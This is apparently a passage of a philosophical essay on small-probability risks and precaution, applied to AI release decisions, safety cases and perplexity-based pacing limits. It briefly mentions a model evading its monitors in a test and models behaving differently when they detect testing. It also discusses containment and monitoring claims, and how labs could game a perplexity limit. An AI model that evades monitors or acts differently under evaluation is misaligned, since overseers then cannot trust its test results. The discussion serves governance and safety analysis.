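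Kosonen's version with losses is more worrying, and it fits a decision about AI well. Suppose a developer with the same 1% threshold is about to release a system. There is a 3% chance that a warning sign will appear before the release is complete. If one appears, continuing would have a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. If none appears, the system is safe. Without the power to stop, the overall chance of catastrophe is 3% × 30% = 0.9%, which is below the threshold, so the developer ignores it.

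If the warning appeared, the developer would want to stop, because 30% is far above the threshold. In advance, however, the developer sees the power to stop as a drawback, because it brings a 3% chance of losing the benefit of 100 units and protects only against a catastrophe the developer is ignoring. The release seems to be worth 100 units without the power to stop and 97 with it, so the developer would give up as much as 3 units of benefit to have the off switch removed.

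If every probability is counted, the release is worth 97 with the off switch and 0.991 × 100 − 0.009 × 10,000 = 9.1 without it, so the developer would be paying to make its position much worse.

Kosonen considers several ways to avoid being exploited. People could ignore what they will choose later and take whichever offer looks best at the time. This defeats the first pump, but a trader can still exploit them with a different series of offers. They could also make a plan and stick to it. The owner of the ticket would then refuse the trader's second offer, which seems reasonable. But the developer would have to continue the release after seeing the warning, despite a 30% chance of catastrophe, and Kosonen thinks no reasonable theory recommends this. A rule against paying for something you could keep for free does not help much, because the trader can change the odds slightly so that the two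 tickets are no longer the same.

A defender of thresholds could say that the ticket's owner could never really have kept it, given what they would do later. Kosonen replies that the owner's preferences are what is being judged, so pointing out that those preferences left no alternative doesn't defend them.

A very low threshold makes the problem smaller. With Monton's threshold, the warning sign in the developer's case would need a probability of around one in a quadrillion, and removing the off switch would do almost no harm on average unless the catastrophe was astronomically bad. But this reply is weakest when the stakes are astronomical, and people adopt thresholds mainly to deal with such stakes.

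### Maximin and the trigger for precaution

Maximin is timid about gains. It rejects the devil's first swap, whatever the prize, because the new ticket might not work. But it is even more extreme about losses than reckless versions of expected value. A person who maximizes expected value will make a large sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk only if the possible loss is enormous, while a person who follows maximin will do so even if the possible loss is only slightly worse than the sacrifice.

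Even so, someone following maximin need not pay a mugger who makes threats. The mugger might carry out the threat even if paid, so the worst outcome is the same either way.

Gardiner's condition that a threat must be realistic rules out Pascal's mugging, but it works like a threshold below which probabilities are ignored, stated in words instead of as a number. Price suggests that people need more confidence before they ignore a more disastrous failure, which amounts to a threshold that falls as the stakes rise. This view is reckless about losses if the threshold can fall without limit, and timid about them if it stops somewhere.

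How a precautionary rule treats small probabilities depends on the evidence it requires. If the rule requires some scientific evidence of harm, regulators can dismiss the mugger, who offers only his word. This improves on a plain probability threshold because regulators must ask where a probability came from. They can examine a test in which a model evaded its monitors, but there is no evidence to examine behind Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion, which he made up on the spot.

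But evidence comes in degrees, so the trigger also has a cutoff. Suppose the evidence for one threat is just strong enough to require action, and the evidence for another falls just short. The regulator must act on the first and may ignore the second, even if the second would be a billion times worse. Regulators could avoid this timidity about losses by lowering the trigger, but if they keep lowering it, a bare possibility will eventually be enough to require action, and they will have to take the mugger seriously.

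### Whether courage avoids the problem

Aristotle's account of courage seems to fit this problem, because recklessness and timidity sound like the vices on either side of courage. A courageous person would surely accept some of the devil's deals and then stop.

Stopping after 100 swaps, with a 90.5% chance of 10¹⁰⁰ years, seems very reasonable. But the devil can then offer to multiply the next prize by a million instead of ten. If a large enough prize would tempt the person at every stage, he can get them to keep swapping until their chance of winning is 1 in 22,000. If their ranking of the tickets is transitive, it must then place the last ticket above the first, which makes it reckless. If at some stage no prize, however large, would tempt them, the ranking is timid.

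Beckstead and Thomas's argument makes no assumption about how people arrive at their ranking of prospects, so it applies to rankings based on courage or practical wisdom as much as to those based on a formula. If a prudent person's choices follow a transitive ranking, that ranking must be reckless or timid.

A virtue ethicist might reply that some tickets cannot be compared. Russell's example is a choice between a moving one-person show and a three-day hike. Neither seems better, but they are not equally good either, because adding a free sticker to one would not settle the choice. A prudent person might find the ticket they have and the next one incomparable in the same way. But they could then refuse the next one however large its prize, which makes the theory timid.

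They could accept that label, since it names a technical property and proves nothing about their character. Someone content with a 90.5% chance of 10¹⁰⁰ years is hardly a coward. Cases in which refusing means saving far fewer lives are harder. Athanassoulis and Ross say of nuclear power that some outcomes are too terrible to risk even at low probability, a view that leans toward recklessness about losses instead.

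Someone could also give up transitivity and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the first is better than the last. Their preferences would then be circular, and a trader could charge them a little for each swap. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that a trader can exploit circular preferences even in people who see the whole series of offers coming.

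### Refusing to rank the prospects

The remaining response is to deny that practical wisdom ranks all possible prospects. Schwitzgebel (2024) takes this approach in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, adding a fourth option to Beckstead and Thomas's three, which is to reject formal approaches to such decisions. Schwitzgebel argues that decision theory is a tool for certain kinds of choice, and that people can put it aside without being irrational when it gives absurd results.

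Schwitzgebel points out that people made rational decisions for hundreds of thousands of years without formal decision theory, and suggests that the theory may work well for ordinary probabilities but break down for extremely small ones. Physicists similarly use both quantum mechanics and general relativity without having reconciled them, and they do not apply both to every problem. Schwitzgebel says there is no exact point at which decision theory breaks down.

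In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that the problem remains even without the formulas. Anyone disposed to respond in some way to each of the devil's offers will still be reckless, timid or non-transitive. If none of these is acceptable, he argued, the problem is with the idea that there is a right answer. Schwitzgebel replied that it can be reasonable not to commit yourself in advance. If the devil really appeared, there might be a most reasonable response, but nobody has to know now what it would be.

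This reply suits virtue ethics, which does not claim to provide a formula, but it requires a stronger claim than Athanassoulis and Ross make. They deny that a formula can replace judgment. Anyone who gives this reply must also deny that good judgments about all possible risks fit into one consistent ranking.

A serious drawback is that people who do not commit themselves in advance cannot tell others what they will do, and the theory gives them no guidance when the stakes are greatest. The vague boundary is also easy to abuse. A developer could dismiss a 1 in 10,000 risk as too small to include in the calculation, and a critic could do the same with a 1 in 10,000 chance that the system will prevent a disaster. Schwitzgebel's view is most convincing for probabilities like 1 in 10³⁰, which nobody could estimate, but it gives little support to ignoring a risk that tests or past failures can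 help to measure.

### The total risk and one decision's share of it

Concern about the total risk of AI catastrophe is not a Pascal's mugging, although some critics dismiss it as one. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction is 0.38%, which is low compared with the AI experts' estimates but still 38 times Buffon's threshold. These estimates may be wrong, but someone who accepts them cannot dismiss the risk merely because its probability is small.

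One person's effect on the total risk can still be tiny. Kosonen considers a donor with $10,000 to spend on AI safety. On deliberately cautious assumptions, the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction is 0.1% over the next century, and $1 billion of safety work would remove a hundredth of that risk. The donor would then lower the risk by 1 in 10 billion. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, this saves 0.8 lives on average. Kosonen estimates that the same money would save 2.5 lives if spent on malaria bed nets, so the case for giving it to AI safety depends on counting future generations or on less cautious assumptions.

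If the donor ignores any probability below one in a billion, they will ignore their own effect on AI risk, and so will every similar donor. Yet 100,000 of them would together provide the $1 billion and lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is well above the threshold and would save 80,000 living people on average. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks to voting, where one person is also very unlikely to change the result. The comparison is fair as long as the individual efforts add up, whereas giving a mugger your wallet is no more sensible when thousands of other people do it too.

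A leading AI developer has much more influence than a donor. In the release example, when *p* is 1%, choosing staged release over immediate release lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 125. That reduction is large enough to take seriously without a theory of tiny probabilities. Such a theory starts to matter when most of the danger is gone. If a fourth round of tests lowers the chance of catastrophe from 0.008% to 0.0016%, the difference is about 1 in 16,000. A developer would ignore that difference under Buffon's threshold but count it under Monton's.

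Häggström's warning against judging each new model separately also applies to thresholds. If a company makes 1,000 decisions that each carry an independent 1 in 11,000 chance of catastrophe, each risk is below Buffon's threshold, but the combined risk is almost 9%.

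## Whether companies and regulators can follow these approaches

Buffon's threshold would be easy for an official to apply, and US agencies already do something similar. Phillips-Robins (2022) notes in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. Outsiders can easily check whether an official followed such a rule, but the official can get around it by estimating the risk just below the threshold. An approach that suits a wise and honest person may therefore work badly in a company or a government, where people have interests of their own.

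### Steering a calculation through its inputs

Institutions know how to compare expected costs and benefits. US agencies do this for proposed regulations, and Phillips-Robins wants them to do it for catastrophic risks too. Like Friedman, he thinks that officials who refuse to estimate a probability still implicitly assume one when they choose a policy. If an agency publishes its figures, anyone can repeat the calculation.

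The figures themselves are easier to manipulate. In the release example, staged release beats immediate release by about 70 units when *p* is 1%. A developer who wants to release immediately can reverse this ranking by valuing the catastrophe at −1,000 instead of −10,000, which makes immediate release worth 89 and staged release 87.1. An auditor who checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong, because the calculation is still correct.

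The cost of human extinction is hard to estimate. Phillips-Robins cites the legal scholar Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" of $600 trillion, and other estimates are far higher. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $600 million at Posner's figure and $60 billion at 100 times that figure.

A regulator can limit this freedom by fixing the value assigned to a catastrophe in advance, much as US agencies use standard values for a life. The developer would still have a lot of influence over the probability estimate, because it runs most of the tests.

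Maximin is harder to manipulate because it ignores probabilities, though a developer can still manipulate it by leaving a terrible outcome off the list. The bigger problem for an institution is that maximin is often useless as a guide to decisions. Phillips-Robins describes a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious defect that trials missed. A regulator following maximin would have to reject it. Maximin would not help an official preparing for a pandemic choose a policy, because every available policy leaves some chance of the worst case.

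### Where the numbers stop helping

Even an honest analyst can get unreliable results when a risk has a "fat tail", meaning that extreme events are much more common than in a normal distribution. Human height has no fat tail, so nobody is twice as tall as the average person. Pandemics, wars, earthquakes and stock prices all have fat tails. For example, the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 between 1871 and 2021 was about 50%, whereas the expected maximum under a normal distribution with the same average and spread is about 16%.

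The right policy can depend on the shape of a probability distribution's tail, even when nobody knows that shape. In Phillips-Robins's climate example, a doubling of carbon dioxide has about a 5% chance of causing more than five degrees of warming. If the possible temperatures follow a normal distribution, there is little chance of warming above about six degrees. If the distribution has a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees could be above 1%.

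The economist Martin Weitzman showed that a fat enough tail, combined with standard assumptions about risk aversion, can make the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should spend almost everything it has on preventing the catastrophe. Analysts can avoid this result by capping how bad an outcome can be, but their answer may depend heavily on the cap. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than *x* is 1/√*x* for any *x* above 1. The average loss is then 199 with a cap of 10,000 and 1,999 with a cap of one million.

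Phillips-Robins answers Pascal's mugging much as Bostrom's Pascal does, by trusting a claim less as the promised benefit grows. A rule might plausibly save ten lives, but a claim that it will save billions may be a sign of an error in the analysis. In some statistical models, credibility falls so fast that a policy's expected value falls as its claimed benefit rises.

He therefore wants agencies to start with the numbers, treat them as a rough guide and also make a convincing case in words. A developer would have to explain how a disaster could happen and what evidence suggests it might. This is a useful second test, but it would be a poor replacement for the numbers because people can write a persuasive story for almost any policy.

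### Who decides when precaution applies

Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle partly because officials need probabilities to decide which threats are plausible enough to count. AI companies partly avoid this problem by using a model's capabilities as the trigger for safeguards. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI undertakes not to release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards that do this during development.

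OpenAI has applied the higher threshold at least once, in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI means by this that the model, if suitably equipped, can find new security holes in a wide range of strongly defended targets and work out how to attack them largely unaided. Outsiders with access to the model can test this claim themselves.

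It is much harder to check whether OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, because the phrase isn't defined by a number. An internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject its advice, although a board committee oversees them. OpenAI can also change the rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting them in August because they were out of date. That is a good reason, but outsiders may struggle to tell whether the new rules are better or just more convenient for the company.

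A law could take some of this power away from developers. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety rules based on capabilities, and has backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Officials can also skew how a trigger is applied, because companies lobby them or because they fear blame, but they do not profit from the release.

### Character under time pressure

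Holm objected that virtue gives a regulator no clear instructions. Companies can also easily use it to flatter themselves, by calling an early release courageous or a delay humble. Outsiders have little access to a company's motives, though they can check whether it published unfavorable results and stopped when tests failed.

Some philosophers, including Gilbert Harman and John Doris, doubt that even sincere people have the stable character that virtue ethics describes. On this view, known as situationism, small features of a situation often affect conduct more than character does. Their best-known evidence includes an experiment that the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson reported in 1973.

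Darley and Batson asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to speak about jobs for seminary graduates, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler helps a wounded stranger after two religious men pass him by. The experimenters told some students that they were already late, some that they should go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

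| Degree of hurry | Students | Number who offered help |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Medium | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| High | 10 | 1 (10%) |

Of the students about to discuss the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. Darley and Batson did not find this difference statistically significant. The students' answers to questions about their religious motives did not predict who helped.

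The psychologist Anthony Greenwald reanalyzed the original data in 1975 and argued that they did not justify concluding that the parable had no effect. In 1978 Batson and several colleagues ran a new experiment in which they told some students that the research depended on their arrival. Hurry reduced helping mainly among these students, many of whom may have felt torn between two duties rather than indifferent to the man. Both experiments were small, so the exact percentages mean little.

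Virtue ethicists can reply that Aristotle considered full virtue rare, and that one walk across a campus cannot show whether a person has it. This is a fair defense of the theory, but it does not help a regulator, who cannot assume that the people running an AI company have full virtue. Staff who are rushing to launch before a rival may sincerely believe that colleagues, investors and patients depend on them, as the students in 1978 believed that the researchers depended on them.

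Pressure could change what the developer should do in the release example. Suppose that *p* is 1%. If the developer stops after 63% of bad results, staged release is worth 39.5. If pressure lowers that share to 10%, staged release is worth −2.9 and the developer should hold the system. AI developers may respond to pressure very differently from seminary students, but a company that relies on its staff's good character has reason to find out how they respond.

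A company can also change the situation its employees work in by having people with no launch date to meet judge the tests, and by letting them stop a release without asking permission. OpenAI's rule that staff must pause a run unless they can quickly show an alarm to be false works similarly. Because pausing is the default, an employee who is tired or afraid of annoying a manager needs less courage to do it.

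### Safety cases

Developers who must write a safety case have to set out their argument for safety before they proceed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and training strengthens behavior that earns rewards. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate a run and investigations of misaligned behavior.

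OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extends staged protection to a model's whole life, with separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. The company reviews a model before moving it from one stage to the next.

A good safety case shows which claims its conclusion depends on. A company might argue that a training run is safe because the model cannot reach the internet, monitors would notice if it tried, and staff could stop the run in time. Independent engineers could test these claims by trying to break the containment and by setting off a false alarm to see how people respond. They could also time whether a run's output stops within OpenAI's 35-second limit.

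Claims about the model's own behavior are much harder to verify, particularly if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity.

Small doubts also add up. If a safety case depends on five independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, there is almost a 5% chance that at least one is false. Whoever writes the case may not notice that they have left out a doubtful claim, especially if they want the project to go ahead. Safety cases are therefore most useful when a skilled outsider can see the evidence and has the power to reject the argument.

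### Limits on how fast capability may grow

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing a limit partly on a single measurement, perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it predicted the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *P*(token *i* given the tokens before it)]

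Here *N* is the number of tokens. A model has a perplexity of 2 if it gives every correct token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gives each a probability of one quarter. Lower perplexity is better. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, and Pachocki's measure uses the loss after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes the proposal, under which developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. Pachocki expected powerful new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 but did not know what they would be.

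OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they set no exact threshold and argued that a company holding back alone could fall behind.

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. The two companies therefore agree that developers need some way to control the pace, but disagree about how far perplexity can help. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could game it, and that a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

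Good evidence supports the first objection. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, despite being almost three years apart. A limit at GPT-4's level would have prevented very little of OpenAI's progress in that time.

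A limit might still slow progress considerably now. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight reasoning models of a given perplexity improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, which Ivanov considers uncertain, a limit could at most halve the pace.

Comparing companies by their models' perplexity per token can be misleading. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 50 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 2 and 1.25. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

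Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could easily create a shared set of test texts. They worry more that companies would cheat. For example, a company could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z, which would make its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice that, but they might have to inspect training data and algorithms to find subtler tricks. Even so, Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be harder to game than a promise to write an adequate safety case.

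Larsen and colleagues also worry that company researchers could keep discovering better training methods during the pause, then use them all at once when the limit was lifted or broken. They would therefore restrict progress on these methods too. Even without that restriction, they support Pachocki's proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, though Pachocki did not name one. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) makes a similar complaint about the whole debate, that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

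A perplexity limit is a precautionary rule whose trigger is measurable but only loosely connected to danger. Safety cases address danger more directly but leave more room for argument. Using the limit to decide when developers must stop, and a safety case to decide when they may continue, would make it harder to avoid the question of safety altogether.

### Expected value with virtuous habits

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought utilitarians should usually follow good habits and save detailed calculation for when they have time and information. An AI company could similarly use expected value to choose its general policies and judge them afterward, while its staff made a habit of reporting bad results and releasing powerful systems in stages.

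Habits can protect a company from its own optimism. Suppose it estimates *p* at 0.1% for every system, which makes immediate release look best. If it always stages releases instead, it loses about 2 units per system when the estimate is right but saves about 70 when *p* is really 1%. The habit is worthwhile if *p* is really 1% for more than about one system in 36. Outsiders can check whether the company follows the habit and compare its forecasts with what happened.

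The habit would sometimes be a mistake, such as when patients would die during the delay. But if managers can make an exception whenever a calculation favors one, their decisions will again depend on optimistic estimates. Requiring an outsider to approve exceptions would help. A virtue ethicist would also object that under this arrangement the company values honesty only for its results, so staff might lie when lying seemed likely to do more good. The company would also still have to decide whether future people count before it could choose the best habits.

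### Wedgwood's theory in an institution

Wedgwood includes the virtues in the expected-value calculation by adding up how far an act is likely to fall short of each one. This avoids a problem with simply minimizing wrongdoing. If withholding a system could never be wrong, developers who followed that rule would have to withhold every system that might hurt anyone unjustly.

Wedgwood illustrates the problem with a case from the philosopher Seth Lazar. Alice can survive an attack only by killing Bill, and she is 90% sure that Bill ordered it. Letting herself die would certainly not be wrong, so a rule of minimizing expected wrongness would require it. Wedgwood instead assigns 10 points of vice to killing Bill if he is innocent and 10 to Alice's failure to protect herself. Killing Bill then has an expected vice of 1 (10% of 10) and dying has 10, so Alice may defend herself.

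The same method can be used to decide whether to release a system. Suppose withholding a safe system has 2 points of vice because it fails patients, and a catastrophe after a staged release has *J* points for injustice to the victims. When *p* is 1%, withholding has an expected vice of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. Staged release has an expected vice of 0.002 × *J*, if the short delay is too minor to count, so it is better when *J* is below 990.

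If reasonable people could set *J* anywhere between 200 and 5,000, neither choice is wrong on Wedgwood's account, because each does better on some reasonable weighting. This allows for honest disagreement, but a regulator would have to narrow the range before it could forbid either choice as wrong.

A company might also try to exploit Wedgwood's view that self-interest, which he calls prudence, is a virtue. On his theory, an act is not wrong if it comes out best on a reasonable weighting that favors self-interest. That seems right for Alice, whose life is in danger, but a company might claim the same allowance for its profits. An institution that used the theory would need a rule against this.

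Egan (2023), in *Comments on Ralph Wedgwood, “Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics”*, asks whether weights can represent every serious view about the virtues. Perhaps no gain in some virtues should make up for a loss in others. Egan gives the example of a judge who is more eloquent when announcing guilty verdicts. Eloquence should not count at all toward convicting an innocent person, but with ordinary weights, enough of it could justify the conviction.

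Wedgwood can answer cases like this one because he allows that some considerations give no reason at all. A company could likewise ignore the publicity it would get from a release, but it could not ignore patients' lives in the same way. If it gave justice absolute priority over those lives, it could never release a system with even a tiny chance of harming someone unjustly, which would bring back the main problem with maximin.

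Egan also asks how much the framework has to do with virtue, since the same mathematics could combine any conflicting values. This generality is an advantage for a regulator, because officials who reject virtue ethics could still use the framework to assess consent, fairness and benefits separately and publish the weight they gave to each.

Wedgwood's formula uses the probability of each situation given that the person performs the act, and Egan points out that an act can be evidence about a situation without changing it. Suppose 5% of the systems a company withholds are dangerous, compared with 0.5% of those it releases. A manager who treated the decision to release a doubtful system as evidence that it is safe would use the 0.5% figure and value staged release at about 80. If the real probability of danger is 5%, the value of staged release is −14.5. A company can avoid this mistake by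 recording its estimate of the danger before anyone decides what to do.

### Deliberation when moral theories conflict

Wedgwood's method assumes that people accept his theory, but a regulator may be unsure which moral theory is right. One popular proposal is to score each option under every theory and average the scores, giving more weight to theories that seem more likely to be true. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) tests this proposal on the example of a government considering a pandemic lockdown. The percentages show the government's confidence in each theory, and all the numbers are invented.

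| Option | Utilitarian (30%) | Social justice (50%) | Libertarian (20%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

A full lockdown has the highest average score. If the government uses only each theory's ranking of the options, a partial lockdown wins. If it applies maximin across the theories, it should choose no lockdown, because that option's lowest score is 10 and the others' are 5 and 0.

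The average also requires a common scale for theories that measure different things. Doubling all the libertarian scores would not change what a libertarian recommends, but it would raise the average for no lockdown to 38, making it the highest. An AI company would have as much room to manipulate the result by choosing these scales as by choosing the value of a catastrophe.

Van de Poel mainly objects that a score does not justify imposing a risk on people. Citizens who ask why they must stay at home deserve a moral reason, and a score is not one. Someone exposed to a dangerous AI system could make the same objection.

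He wants decision-makers to discuss consent, harm, benefits and fairness together, and look for a decision that fits their considered judgments about all of them. They don't have to assume that only one theory is right. Moral doubt can be a reason to take extra precautions or to choose a policy they can adjust later, such as a staged release or a pause with a fixed review date.

Van de Poel suggests using a method from Hansson, in which people imagine looking back on a decision from several possible futures. They would judge each future by different moral theories and try to avoid any that would be unacceptable under a credible theory. An AI developer might imagine explaining itself to the victims of an attack that its tests missed, then to the families of patients who died while a safe system went unused. If every option could lead to an unacceptable future and the developer had to choose,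 it could look for the least unacceptable one.

Outsiders can check who took part in such a discussion, what reasons they gave and whether they answered objections, but cannot easily check how well they weighed the reasons. A company can also bias the process by inviting only people who agree with it or by deciding the outcome beforehand. Van de Poel does not claim to have a complete method.

Deliberation is also too slow for an engineer who has half an hour to respond to an alarm. It is better suited to setting rules in advance about how much risk is acceptable, what evidence a developer must provide and who can stop a release. The engineer could then follow a rule that people had time to debate.
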